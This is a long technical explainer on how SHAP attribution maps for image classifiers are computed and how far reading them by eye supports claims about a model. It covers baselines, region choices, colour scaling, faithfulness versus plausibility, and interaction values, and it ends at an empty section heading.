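# Reading SHAP maps by eye as evidence about how an image model behaves

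## What a SHAP map shows and what a reader claims from it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "greyhound", "soup bowl" and "eel". Most are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the numbers in those layers, often millions of them, and nobody can tell by reading them why one photograph scored high for "greyhound". People often use an attribution map instead, which colours the parts of an input picture by their computed contribution to the model's output. Attribution maps are also called saliency maps or heatmaps.

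People use these maps to find faults and to check for bias. Garbin's *Machine learning interpretability with feature attribution* gives an example of each. One network predicted disease from the metal tags that technicians place on X-ray patients, and another predicted people's professions from their faces and labelled every woman "nurse". In both cases somebody looked at a coloured picture, named the coloured part and drew a conclusion about the network. How well the picture supports the conclusion depends first on what the colours stand for, which differs between methods.

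Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps* sorts saliency methods into two families. Gradient methods compute how the model's score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the image and record how the score changes. Molnar places SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in the perturbation family. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP as a general method for any kind of input, including images.

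### How a region gets its SHAP value

SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what it earns jointly. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player the amount that player adds on joining the group, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. For an image, the players are regions (pixels, grid squares or larger segments), and the amount to be divided is the network's score for one class. Regions that have not yet joined are hidden by replacing them with a baseline, such as black, blur or pixels from other images, and the choice of baseline can change the map.

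Write N for the set of all n regions and v(S) for the score when only the regions in the set S are visible and the baseline covers the rest. The SHAP value of region i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the gain in score from revealing region i when the regions in S are already visible. The first bracket is a weight: the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

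Suppose a photograph of a dog has only two regions, one with the ear and one with the collar. The score for "dog" is 0.1 with nothing shown, 0.5 with only the ear, 0.3 with only the collar and 0.9 with both. The regions can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Gain from the ear | Gain from the collar |
|---|---|---|
| Ear first, then collar | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
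| Collar first, then ear | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values sum to 0.8, which is 0.9 minus 0.1. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it holds for any number of regions. The ear's value of 0.5 is halfway between what the ear adds on its own (0.4) and what the score loses when only the ear is hidden (0.6). Together, the ear and the collar add 0.2 more than the sum of their separate gains, and the formula splits this surplus evenly.

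Lundberg and Lee also prove that only one way of assigning additive credit satisfies local accuracy and two further properties. The first is that an absent input gets no credit. The second is that an input's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present. The proof is an argument for SHAP over its rivals, but it takes v as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the choice of v, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent, as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. It concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

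Calculating SHAP values exactly for n regions requires 2ⁿ scores. If each pixel is a region, even a 28 by 28 image has 784 regions and needs too many scores to compute, so the software estimates the values. Kernel SHAP runs the network on a sample of partly hidden images and fits a weighted regression to the scores. Deep SHAP works backwards through the network's layers and is much faster, but it treats the inputs as independent and the network as closer to linear than it is.

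Every SHAP map belongs to one class, so a picture of a wading bird gets one map for "American egret" and another for "flamingo". The SHAP project's notebook *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* draws maps only for the four highest-scoring of ResNet50's 1,000 classes. It hides parts of a photograph by inpainting, which fills a gap from its surroundings, and recommends 300 to 500 runs of the network for a reasonably fine map.

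### A published reading of handwritten digits

*Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* (Garbin, 2021) shows what people do with such maps. Garbin trained two networks on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. One network classified 97% of the digits correctly and the other 87%. He computed maps with DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's version of Deep SHAP, using a fairly small set of other digit images as the baseline. Each digit had a row of ten maps, one for each class from 0 to 9, with red where pixels raised that class's score and blue where they lowered it. His next listed step was to "review and annotate" some of the maps.

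For a "1", he writes that the vertical pixels at the centre raise the probability of the class, "as we would expect", and that the empty space around the line does too. For two images of an "8", he says the blanks inside the top loop and on either side of the waist are important for defining an 8. He finds one "2" easy to read. A second "2" makes less sense to him because the strongest colours are on the map for "7", almost as if the network had "worked harder" to reject a 7 than to recognise a 2. He warns that the colour scale of the second example covers a range ten times as large.

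The weaker network misclassified a "0" as a "5", with barely one percentage point between the two. Garbin can explain the classes that lost. The empty middle counts towards "0", as he had seen in other zeros, and the top and bottom curves resemble the loops of an "8". The winning "5" is the hardest to explain because its map shows little more than a few red pixels.

An annotated reading consists of marks and labels of this kind and the conclusions drawn from them. Garbin calls his own reading a first foray into the subject, lists open questions, and cautions that an odd-looking attribution may come from the explainer's approximations and not from the network. He does not extend this caution to attributions that look sensible, but they can come from the same approximations, and a reader has less reason to question them.

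### Four claims a reader may make

Garbin's commentary, like most commentary on SHAP maps, mixes claims of different strength. The weakest is the region claim, that a particular region raised the score in this image against this baseline. It adds almost nothing to what the map shows. If the estimate is accurate, a region with a SHAP value of 0.5 did raise the score by 0.5, averaged over the orders in which regions can be added. Garbin's remark about the central pixels of the "1" is a region claim. Region claims concern only the network's score, so a red patch on a lung does not show that the patch is a sign of disease. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attribution with causal effect as a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields.

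In a feature claim, the reader also names what they think the model used in the image, such as a dog's ear. The region that contains the ear also contains fur of a certain texture, an edge against the background and perhaps part of the sofa. The map shows credit for the region as a whole, and the reader chooses one of the things in it. Garbin's "top loop" is such a choice, because a network that merely responded to a pale patch at that height could produce similar colours on the map.

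*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example in which the attention maps of a dog photograph look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Knowing where a network looks therefore does not show what it does there. SHAP maps are more constrained because their values have signs and, for each class, must sum to the difference between the scores for the full image and the baseline. If that difference is not the same for the husky and the flute, their SHAP maps must differ. But a SHAP value also assigns credit to an area, so it still does not identify what the network does there.

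The general claim, that the model relies on this feature across inputs, extends to a whole population of images, of which the reader has usually seen a handful. Garbin's account of what defines an 8 rests on two images. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) takes the same step with gradient maps of a "4" and a "9". It interprets bright pixels as a "vertical stem" and a "cross-bar". Then, because a heavily pruned copy of the network gives a similar map, it concludes that the copy has kept the "learned attentional strategy" of the original. That may well be true, but similar maps for a few digits are weak evidence for a claim about strategy. Garbin's two images of a "2" show how much one network's maps can differ within a single class.

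An auditor concerned with gender or race wants to make an absence claim, that the model does not use the feature. To support it, the reader has to rule out every image in which the feature might matter, and trust that the feature would have shown up in colour if the model had used it. A user study in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi et al., 2020) gives reason to doubt that it would have shown up. Saliency maps usually do not highlight general attributes of an image, because such attributes belong to no particular pixels, and the maps may even lead people to give those attributes less weight. SHAP maps share this limitation because they too can only colour regions. If a network responds to the overall contrast of an X-ray, no single region can show it.

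### Faithfulness and plausibility

Readers can easily confuse a map's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computes, with its plausibility, which is how well it matches what a person expects to see. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, calls a pneumonia heatmap plausible when it highlights the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. A network that diagnoses from the metal tag could have a faithful map that no radiologist finds plausible, and the map would be valuable because it shows the network using something radiologists did not expect.

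Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures plausibility. The worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one a judge relies on when deciding about a defendant. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language systems, but their argument applies to any attribution map.

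Jacovi and Goldberg list the original SHAP paper among the works that do not clearly separate whether an explanation looks right to people from whether it is faithful to the model. Lundberg and Lee asked groups of 30 and 52 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to assign credit in two small problems, and reported the most common answers. In one problem, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. When both are present, SHAP gives each symptom a value of 1, the average of its effect when added first (5) and second (−3). The human answers agreed with SHAP much more than with rival methods. The test was reasonable for these problems because participants could fully understand the scoring rules. Nobody understands an image network that fully, so the result is no evidence that a SHAP map which looks right on a photograph is faithful.

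*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) measures this gap in two models that estimate from ultrasound video how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The maps overlapped an expert's tracing of the ventricle at 3.55 times the chance level for the first model and 4.20 times for the second, an 18% difference. Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle with ultrasound texture from elsewhere in the picture. This changed the first model's estimate only twice as much as replacing a control area of equal size did, but changed the second model's six times as much. In 62% of cases, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the region the map had highlighted appreciably changed the first model's estimate.

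The first model's maps came from Chefer relevance and the second's from Grad-CAM, so the comparison mixes a difference between methods with the difference between models. Within the first model, where this problem does not arise, the overlap in a given case predicted whether the model depended on the ventricle in that case no better than chance. Han and Kim did not test SHAP. Judging a SHAP map by how well it fits an expert's tracing would still measure plausibility, although SHAP values may track dependence more closely because they come from hiding regions.

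Two 2026 papers on image classifiers explicitly warn that a plausible map is not evidence of faithfulness, and both tested Grad-CAM maps by removing pixels. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), on plant disease, removing the highest-rated pixels first did not lower the score faster than removing pixels at random. The paper attributes this to the evidence being spread over the whole leaf. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the sharper of two kinds of map was less faithful, though a reader choosing by eye might well have preferred it. When the network saw only the region this map highlighted, its confidence fell by 97% on average.

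There is no ground truth for checking whether a map is faithful to the model. Molnar shows a bowl of ramen for which one method highlights the eggs and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl, and concedes that nobody knows which is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same problem for language models, where researchers assess faithfulness through proxies whose results vary with task and model. Rudin concludes that "explanations must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation loses information but want faithfulness judged by degree, since a method might be faithful enough for some models or some inputs. Their position is more useful here, because a map can be wrong in places and still be informative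 about a particular claim.

### How much a reading should change a belief

A reading's value as evidence depends on how often a reader would have written the same thing if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the reading if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the reading by this ratio gives the odds after it.

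Suppose that 100 of 200 dog classifiers use the ear, so the probability that any one of them does is 50% before a reader looks at its SHAP map. After looking at the maps, readers write "uses the ear" for 80 of the 100 classifiers that use it and 60 of the 100 that do not. Only 80 of these 140 notes are correct, so a note raises the probability to just 57%. Readers write the note about 1.3 times as often for classifiers that use the ear as for those that do not. If they had written it for just 10 of the classifiers that do not use the ear, that ratio would be 8, and 80 of 90 notes would be correct, raising the probability to 89%. Readers identify 80 of the 100 ear-using classifiers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the false notes.

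Readers could easily make many false notes about an ear. People recognise dogs by their ears and expect a network to do the same, which invites confirmation bias, and the ear's strong edges may attract colour for other reasons. Garbin's reading of the "1" has the same problem, as the phrase "as we would expect" shows. Someone who had never seen the map could have written much the same sentence. Few people would name the metal tag on the X-ray unless colour fell on it, so expectation alone produces few false notes there, and the reading is probably stronger evidence.

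The likelihood ratio also depends on the claim. A note that says "ear" can be strong evidence that the region around the ear raised the score in this image, weaker evidence that the ear itself did so, and weaker still that the network relies on ears in general. A reader can't make up for a low ratio simply by making more notes. Two independent notes, each with a ratio of 1.3, would raise a 50% belief to about 63%, but two notes by one person who expects ears are not independent. The rate of false notes is the hardest number to obtain, because measuring it requires networks already known not to use the ear.

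## How regions, masking and colour scales shape the map

Two people can run SHAP on the same network and photograph and get maps that suggest different conclusions, because the map also depends on the regions, the baseline, the number of times the software runs the network, and the colour scale. The user chooses these settings or accepts the defaults. The SHAP library has several explainers, which are programs that estimate SHAP values. The four below differ at nearly every step.

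| Explainer | Regions | What covers the hidden parts | How it averages | Change between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | Rectangles, halved repeatedly | Blur, inpainting or other images | Over the combinations that a tree of rectangles allows | Almost none |
| Kernel | Segments that the user supplies | Anything the user supplies | By regression on randomly sampled combinations | Some, less with more samples |
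| Gradient | Single pixels | Other images | Over gradients on the way from randomly drawn baseline images to the picture | Some, less with more samples |
| Deep | Single pixels | Other images | By layer-by-layer rules, over a fixed set of baseline images | None while the set stays the same |

The Partition and Kernel explainers need only the network's scores for partly hidden images. The Gradient and Deep explainers use the network's internal calculations. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) describes the Gradient explainer as an extension of Integrated Gradients, which adds up a pixel's gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The Deep explainer builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT.

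### Choosing the regions

Users of the Kernel explainer often divide a photograph into a few dozen segments of similarly coloured pixels before running it. These segments stay fixed, so if one contains both an ear and a piece of sofa, the two share a single SHAP value however long the program runs.

The Partition explainer cuts the picture in half across its longer side, cuts each half in the same way, and can continue down to single pixels. It computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to teams. When it calculates what a region adds, it keeps every other team either wholly visible or wholly hidden, so it needs far fewer comparisons. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six players in teams of two, three and one. Calculating the value for a member of the pair takes eight comparisons, compared with 32 under the ordinary Shapley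 formula.

For a picture that the explainer halves repeatedly, the rule is recursive. Let T be a rectangle with halves T₁ and T₂, let region i lie in T₁, and let Q be whatever is already visible outside T. Then

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

Region i gets the average of its values with the other half visible and with the other half hidden. When the halving stops, each pixel in a final rectangle gets an equal share of that rectangle's gain in score.

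Where the boundaries between regions fall can change the SHAP map. Suppose a network gives a photograph a "dog" score of 1 if the collar is visible along with the ear, the eye or both, and 0 otherwise.

| Grouping | Ear | Eye | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Shapley values) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| First cut leaves ear and eye together | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| First cut leaves eye and collar together | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

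In the last row, the ear is added when the eye and the collar are either both hidden or both visible. It doesn't change the score in either case, so it gets no credit. The map would show a blank ear, although the network can use the ear when the eye is covered.

According to SHAP's documentation, Owen values equal ordinary Shapley values for linear models, so the difference comes entirely from parts whose effects depend on one another. The documentation also gives the argument in favour of grouping: a group of closely related features gets the credit it would have had as a single player. That is an advantage if the groups are meaningful, but halving a photograph down the middle takes no account of what is in it. (Values for teams within teams also go by the name of Winter values, and a contributor on GitHub argues that this is the correct name for the Partition explainer's output.)

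### Choosing the baseline

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see with one pixel. Let x be its brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the network's score be w times x. If covering the pixel changes its brightness to the baseline value b, its SHAP value is the score with the pixel visible minus the score with it covered, which is wx − wb, or w(x − b). A network that detects dark lesions has a negative weight, say w = −1. The table gives the SHAP values in this network for a black lesion pixel and a pale skin pixel beside it.

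| Baseline | Lesion pixel (x = 0) | Skin pixel (x = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (b = 0) | 0 | −0.8 |
| Grey (b = 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| White (b = 1) | 1 | 0.2 |

With a black baseline, the SHAP map for this detector of dark lesions shows the lesion as blank and the skin around it as blue. Someone reading the map by eye could conclude that the network ignores the lesion. The calculation is correct, because replacing a black pixel with black leaves the score unchanged. Similarly, Garbin could read the blanks inside an "8" as important only because his baseline consisted of other digits. The empty space in MNIST images is black, so a black baseline would have given those blanks a value of exactly zero, whatever the network did with them.

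For photographs, SHAP's image notebook offers two kinds of inpainting and a blur of adjustable size. Each can hide some kinds of evidence and leave others. Blur largely preserves the colour of a region, so the output of a network that relies on colour may hardly change. Inpainting removes a small spot from plain skin, but it may fill a masked patch of a dog's coat with more fur.

No baseline is neutral. When the whole photograph is hidden, the network in SHAP's notebook still gives one of its 1,000 classes a score of 0.20, 200 times an even share. A SHAP map for that class would explain only the difference between 0.20 and the class's score on the full photograph.

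Teneggi and colleagues call the baseline one of the most important details of any method that removes features. They follow common practice and cover hidden parts with the average of the training images. That choice is justified if the network is linear and the features are independent, but neither condition is strictly true of a network that classifies photographs. A sensible precaution is to compute the map against at least two baselines that differ in brightness and texture. If the colour on the ear appears with both, it is less likely to be a product of the baseline. If it appears with only one, any claim about that region applies only to that baseline.

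### Sampling the combinations

Exact calculation for pixels is impractical even with Owen values. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, Owen values on a balanced tree take about M² model runs for M features. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would then need about 2.5 billion runs, so the Partition explainer has to stop early.

The stopping rule is in an older copy of the explainer's source code, SHAP's *_partition.py*. The default limit is 500 runs of the network. The explainer uses two runs to score the full picture and the fully hidden one, and two more for every cut. It first cuts the rectangles with the largest effect on the score. When it reaches the limit, it assigns credit to each remaining rectangle as a whole.

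Fine detail takes many model runs, because the explainer has to repeat each cut for every arrangement of visible and hidden rectangles higher up the tree. By the code's rule, dividing the picture evenly into 8 rectangles takes 44 runs, 16 rectangles take 172 and 32 take 684. The default limit on runs therefore allows an even grid of only 16 squares, each 56 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 photograph, plus some further cuts where the effects are largest. If a map outlines an ear sharply and leaves the background in big blocks, the explainer used more of its runs around the ear, and the network may respond to equally fine detail elsewhere.

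The search can also miss regions whose effects cancel out. If one half of a rectangle raises the score by 0.3 and the other half lowers it by 0.3, the rectangle's net effect can be close to zero. The explainer is then unlikely to split it, and the area stays blank even though the network responds strongly to both halves. This is a further reason to distrust claims, based on a coarse map, that a region has no effect.

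When a user asks for several classes at once, the explainer ranks rectangles by their largest effect on any of them, so adding "flamingo" to the request can change the map for "American egret". The stated budget can also be wrong. A comment in SHAP's notebook gives it as 500 runs, but the command below sets it to 100.

How much a map varies between runs depends on the explainer. The Partition explainer uses random numbers only to break ties. The Kernel explainer draws its combinations at random, so its maps can change visibly when the sample is small. In the earlier dog photograph, the ear added 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the order. An average over ten randomly drawn orders would typically miss the true value by about 0.03. If the ear had added 0 or 1 instead, the typical error would be about 0.16. In either case, halving the error takes four times as many draws.

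Teneggi and colleagues note that these approximations have no guarantee of accuracy when the number of model runs is small. A user can measure the random part of the error by repeating the calculation with different random seeds. If five repeats give an ear SHAP values of 0.02, 0.07, −0.01, 0.05 and 0.03, the ear is red on four maps and blue on one, so its colour is too unstable to report. Repetition does not reveal errors that every repeat shares, such as those from the baseline or a coarse grid.

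### Colouring the map

On a Partition map, the depth of colour shows credit per pixel, because the pixels in a rectangle share its value equally. A rectangle of 500 pixels with a value of 0.5 therefore looks ten times as strong as a rectangle of 5,000 pixels with the same value. Readers notice the small dark patch first, although the large pale one matters just as much to the score. A larger budget also changes how the map looks, because it produces smaller rectangles.

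The colour scale causes a separate problem, because the same shade can stand for different values in different figures. Snyk, a software-security company, reproduces an older version of SHAP's code for drawing image maps. The code adds up each pixel's SHAP values across the colour channels, collects the absolute values of these sums from all the maps in the figure, and takes their 99.9th percentile as the limit. Full red stands for that limit and full blue for its negative. All the maps in one figure share this scale, but the code calculates a new one for each figure.

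People often draw one figure per image, which gives each image its own colour scale. Suppose the strongest pixels have SHAP values of 0.006 in one photograph and 0.00006 in another. Both photographs show patches of deep red when drawn separately, but the second would look almost blank in a single figure with a shared scale. A reader who looks at the separate figures and records "ear" whenever the ear is red gives a negligible effect the same weight as one a hundred times larger.

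A user who wanted to follow one image through a network's training could not make sense of the sequence of maps by eye because the colour scale changed with every plot. The user proposed a fixed maximum in GitHub's *introduce max_val parameter in image plot*. SHAP's documentation for the image plot lists a setting for the choice of colours but none for their limits. Users can avoid the problem by drawing all the images in one figure or by plotting the values with other software. Other attribution tools have similar defaults. DIANNA stretches its colours over the full range of each map unless the user sets limits, and SignXAI has a function that divides each map by its own 99th percentile, which removes the original units.

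### How far attribution methods disagree

The choice of method matters at least as much as the settings. Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Black Box*, compared five methods on a network that identifies nine species of hardwood from microscope images. The methods were Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Smooth Grad-CAM++, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The average correlation between two methods' maps was 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Even the most similar pair, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, had a correlation of just over 0.4. On drone photographs of fertilised wheat and rye, the average was 0.10.

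None of the maps matched the anatomists' marks well. Plain gradients had the highest correlation with the marks, at less than 0.3. This comparison measures plausibility, and Nieradzik and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use different features from the experts. The disagreement between methods is harder to justify, because all five maps were supposed to explain the same network.

The low correlations probably overstate the disagreement somewhat. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and gradient maps are speckled, so comparing them pixel by pixel would give a low correlation even if both highlighted the same cell. The study's second measure, a divergence that ranges from 0 (identical maps) to 1, averaged only 0.05 on the wood images. Nieradzik and colleagues interpret this as weak agreement too, but a value so close to 0 does not obviously support that interpretation.

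The differences would still have changed what a reader wrote. In one crop photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the soil for the incorrect class "unfertilised" and moved to the plants for the correct class. Plain gradients highlighted the plants for both. A reader using Grad-CAM would have noted that the network judges lack of fertiliser by the soil, while a reader using plain gradients would have noted that it looks at the plants. The study did not include SHAP, so its figures don't directly measure how well two SHAP explainers agree. But the Partition and Gradient explainers differ in regions, baseline and averaging, so a reader has no reason to assume that their maps would match.

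### Regions that follow the image

Two methods from 2026 keep the Shapley approach but replace the regions. ShapBPT, by Rashid and colleagues, uses the same Owen formula and the same kind of adaptive search as the Partition explainer, but builds its tree from the content of the image. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose merged region has the lowest product of squared colour range, area and the square root of the perimeter. Areas of uniform colour merge early, so later cuts tend to run along the edges of objects.

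Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the Partition explainer and other methods in seven experiments. Some of their scores come from insertion and deletion tests, and others measure how well the map overlaps with an outline of the object. An insertion test reveals pixels in order of their value on the map, so a good map makes the network's score rise early; a deletion test hides them in the same order, so the score should fall early. ShapBPT did best overall, and with 100 runs it already beat most of the other methods.

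The overlap scores mostly measure plausibility. They measure accuracy only in an experiment with an artificial model whose output is the visible share of the object, because every pixel of the object then has the same known SHAP value and every other pixel has zero. But this model depends on exactly one complete object, so the experiment favours regions that follow objects.

*ShapBPT* also reports a preference study in which twenty people each saw four images and ranked four maps by how much they helped in understanding the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME (a method that uses fixed segments) in 10% and the Partition explainer in 6%. These rankings measure plausibility. ShapBPT's regions may make a map easier to over-read than the Partition explainer's rectangles, which few readers would mistake for something the network had recognised. ShapBPT builds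 its tree from the colours of the photograph without using the network, so a neat outline of a dog on the map comes from the photograph, and only the amount of colour inside it depends on the network.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses named shapes as regions. The method extracts connected light and dark shapes, many of them nested, and labels each with one of eight sizes and one of six geometric terms such as "circle" or "elongated". It then runs Kernel SHAP on the shapes with a mid-grey baseline. The result can be written as a sentence, for example that a large elongated structure supports the prediction. A fixed procedure assigns the labels, so two readers get the same words, and users can add up the contributions of "small circles" over many images. However, the label describes the region and does not establish that the network responded to the shape.

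When MorphoSHAP reveals a shape, it also reveals any smaller shapes inside it, so a smaller shape can receive credit only when it is revealed before the larger one. Each pixel's value on the map is the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it. Pixels that belong to no shape are never hidden, and they stay blank on the map however much the network depends on them.

Prabhakaran and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on five image collections using three networks. The table gives their averages for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

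| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.253 | 0.685 |
| Kernel SHAP on about 50 colour segments | 0.223 | 0.736 |
| Owen values on rectangles | 0.280 | 0.847 |
| Owen values on ShapBPT's regions | 0.175 | 0.792 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 | 0.876 |

MorphoSHAP has the best averages here, though ShapBPT beat it on one of the two tests in three of the other collections. The two rows with Owen values are more useful for reading maps, because they differ mainly in the regions. ShapBPT's regions do better than plain rectangles on deletion but worse on insertion, a less favourable result than Rashid and colleagues' own. The wood study found a similar conflict, with plain gradients doing better on deletion and Grad-CAM on insertion. The test's own baseline also matters. Nieradzik and colleagues show that starting an insertion test from a blurred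 picture instead of a black one can change its result considerably. A high score therefore supports a map only for the particular way of hiding pixels used in the test.

In one study, 43 participants chose MorphoSHAP's map as the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials, ShapBPT's in 24.6% and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%. These choices again measure plausibility. In another task, participants saw only the parts of an image that a map had selected and had to name the object. They succeeded 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. People could recognise the object from the selected parts, but a network may rely on parts that people would not recognise. Prabhakaran and colleagues caution that their method may work less well when a network relies on fine texture.

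### Settings to report

Another person can reproduce a SHAP map only if its maker reports the following:

- the network's weights, and how the maker resized and rescaled the image;
- the class, any other classes in the same request, and whether the score is a probability or a logit (the raw score before conversion to probabilities), since a region can raise a probability merely by lowering the scores of rival classes;
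- the explainer and the version of the software;
- the regions, including the segmentation method and its settings if there was one;
- the baseline, down to the shade of grey, the size of the blur or the list of baseline images, together with the score for the fully hidden picture;
- the number of runs or samples, the random seed, and the spread of the values over repeated runs;
- any later processing, such as adding up colour channels or taking absolute values, which makes a region that lowered the score look like one that raised it;
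- the SHAP values that full red and full blue stand for.

Publishing the SHAP values as a file of numbers also helps, because others can then redraw the map on a common scale.

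## What SHAP values leave undetermined about a model

Even when computed exactly, with no sampling error, a SHAP map for an image divided into 16 regions condenses 65,536 scores into 16 numbers, because each combination of visible and hidden regions has its own score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, treat this as a counting problem. Given the score for the full input, d SHAP values provide d equations for the 2ᵈ − 1 unknown scores. Many models can therefore share one map, and they may respond quite differently when the picture changes.

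### Different models with the same map

Two regions are enough to show this. The three models below all give a photograph a "dog" score of 1 when the ear and the collar are both visible, and 0 when both are hidden.

| | Either is enough | Each adds half | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with only the ear | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score with only the collar | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
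| Score with ear and collar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of the ear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value of the collar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score lost by hiding only the ear | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the "either" model, the ear adds 1 to the score if it is revealed before the collar and 0 if it is revealed after. In the "both" model, it adds 0 if it is revealed before the collar and 1 if it is revealed after. The ear's average over the two orders is 0.5 in each model, so the three maps are identical. But hiding only the ear leaves the "either" model's score unchanged and reduces the "both" model's score to 0.

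A region claim about the ear is true of all three models. But readers often make a stronger claim, such as "without the ear, the network would not have recognised the dog". That claim is true of the "both" model and false of the "either" model, and a reader cannot tell from the map which of the two produced it.

Models of the "either" kind are probably common, because a photograph of a dog usually contains several features that would each be enough to identify it. This redundancy could also explain why Han and Kim's replacements often made little difference to their first ultrasound model.

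### Interaction values and their cost

An interaction value measures how much two regions add together beyond what they add separately. For the ear and the collar, it is

I = v(ear and collar) − v(ear) − v(collar) + v(nothing)

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the "either" model, 0 for the model in which each region adds half, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the "both" model. A negative value means either region can substitute for the other, and a positive value means they add more together than separately. In the first section's dog photograph, the interaction was the surplus of 0.2 that the SHAP formula split evenly between the ear and the collar. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) confirms that individual Shapley values cannot reveal such synergies or redundancies.

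*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes an equivalent calculation, in which the ear's Shapley value with the collar always hidden is subtracted from its value with the collar always visible. The result is −1 for the "either" model (0 − 1) and 1 for the "both" model (1 − 0).

With more than two regions, the result depends on what else is visible, so the calculation averages over the other regions. The Shapley interaction index, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) traces to Grabisch and Roubens (1999), is

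Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out both i and j.

With one value per pair, 16 regions give 120 values and 50 regions give 1,225, which is far more than anyone can take in by eye. Exact calculation again needs all 2ⁿ scores for n regions, so the software has to sample. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) saves computation by using each run of the network to update the estimates for every pair. For each pair, it adds the score of a random combination of visible regions to one of four running averages, depending on which members of the pair are visible.

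Estimating interactions still takes many model runs. The tests in *SHAP-IQ* (2023) allowed up to 16,384 runs per input, compared with the Partition explainer's default of 500, and took about 2,000 hours of processor time in total. The models included ResNet18, a fairly small image network. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) still describes current estimators of interactions as either slow or inaccurate. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), a sample that was too small produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features when the real effect belonged to a larger group.

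*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) cites evidence that most interactions in most networks are close to zero. If so, a user needs only the few large ones, though finding them still takes many runs. Interaction values also share a weakness with SHAP values, because both depend on the baseline, as *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) points out for image classifiers.

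Interactions between pairs of regions can also fail to distinguish models that behave differently. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a majority vote. In its smallest version, the score is 1 if at least two of three regions are visible, and each region has a SHAP value of one third. Each pair has an interaction of +1 when the third region is hidden and −1 when it is visible, which averages to 0. A model in which each region simply adds a third would have the same SHAP values and the same average pair interactions. But hiding one of the three regions would lower that model's score by a third and leave the majority vote's score unchanged. Only the interaction among all three regions distinguishes the two models (−2 for the majority vote and 0 for the other).

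### The impossibility theorem

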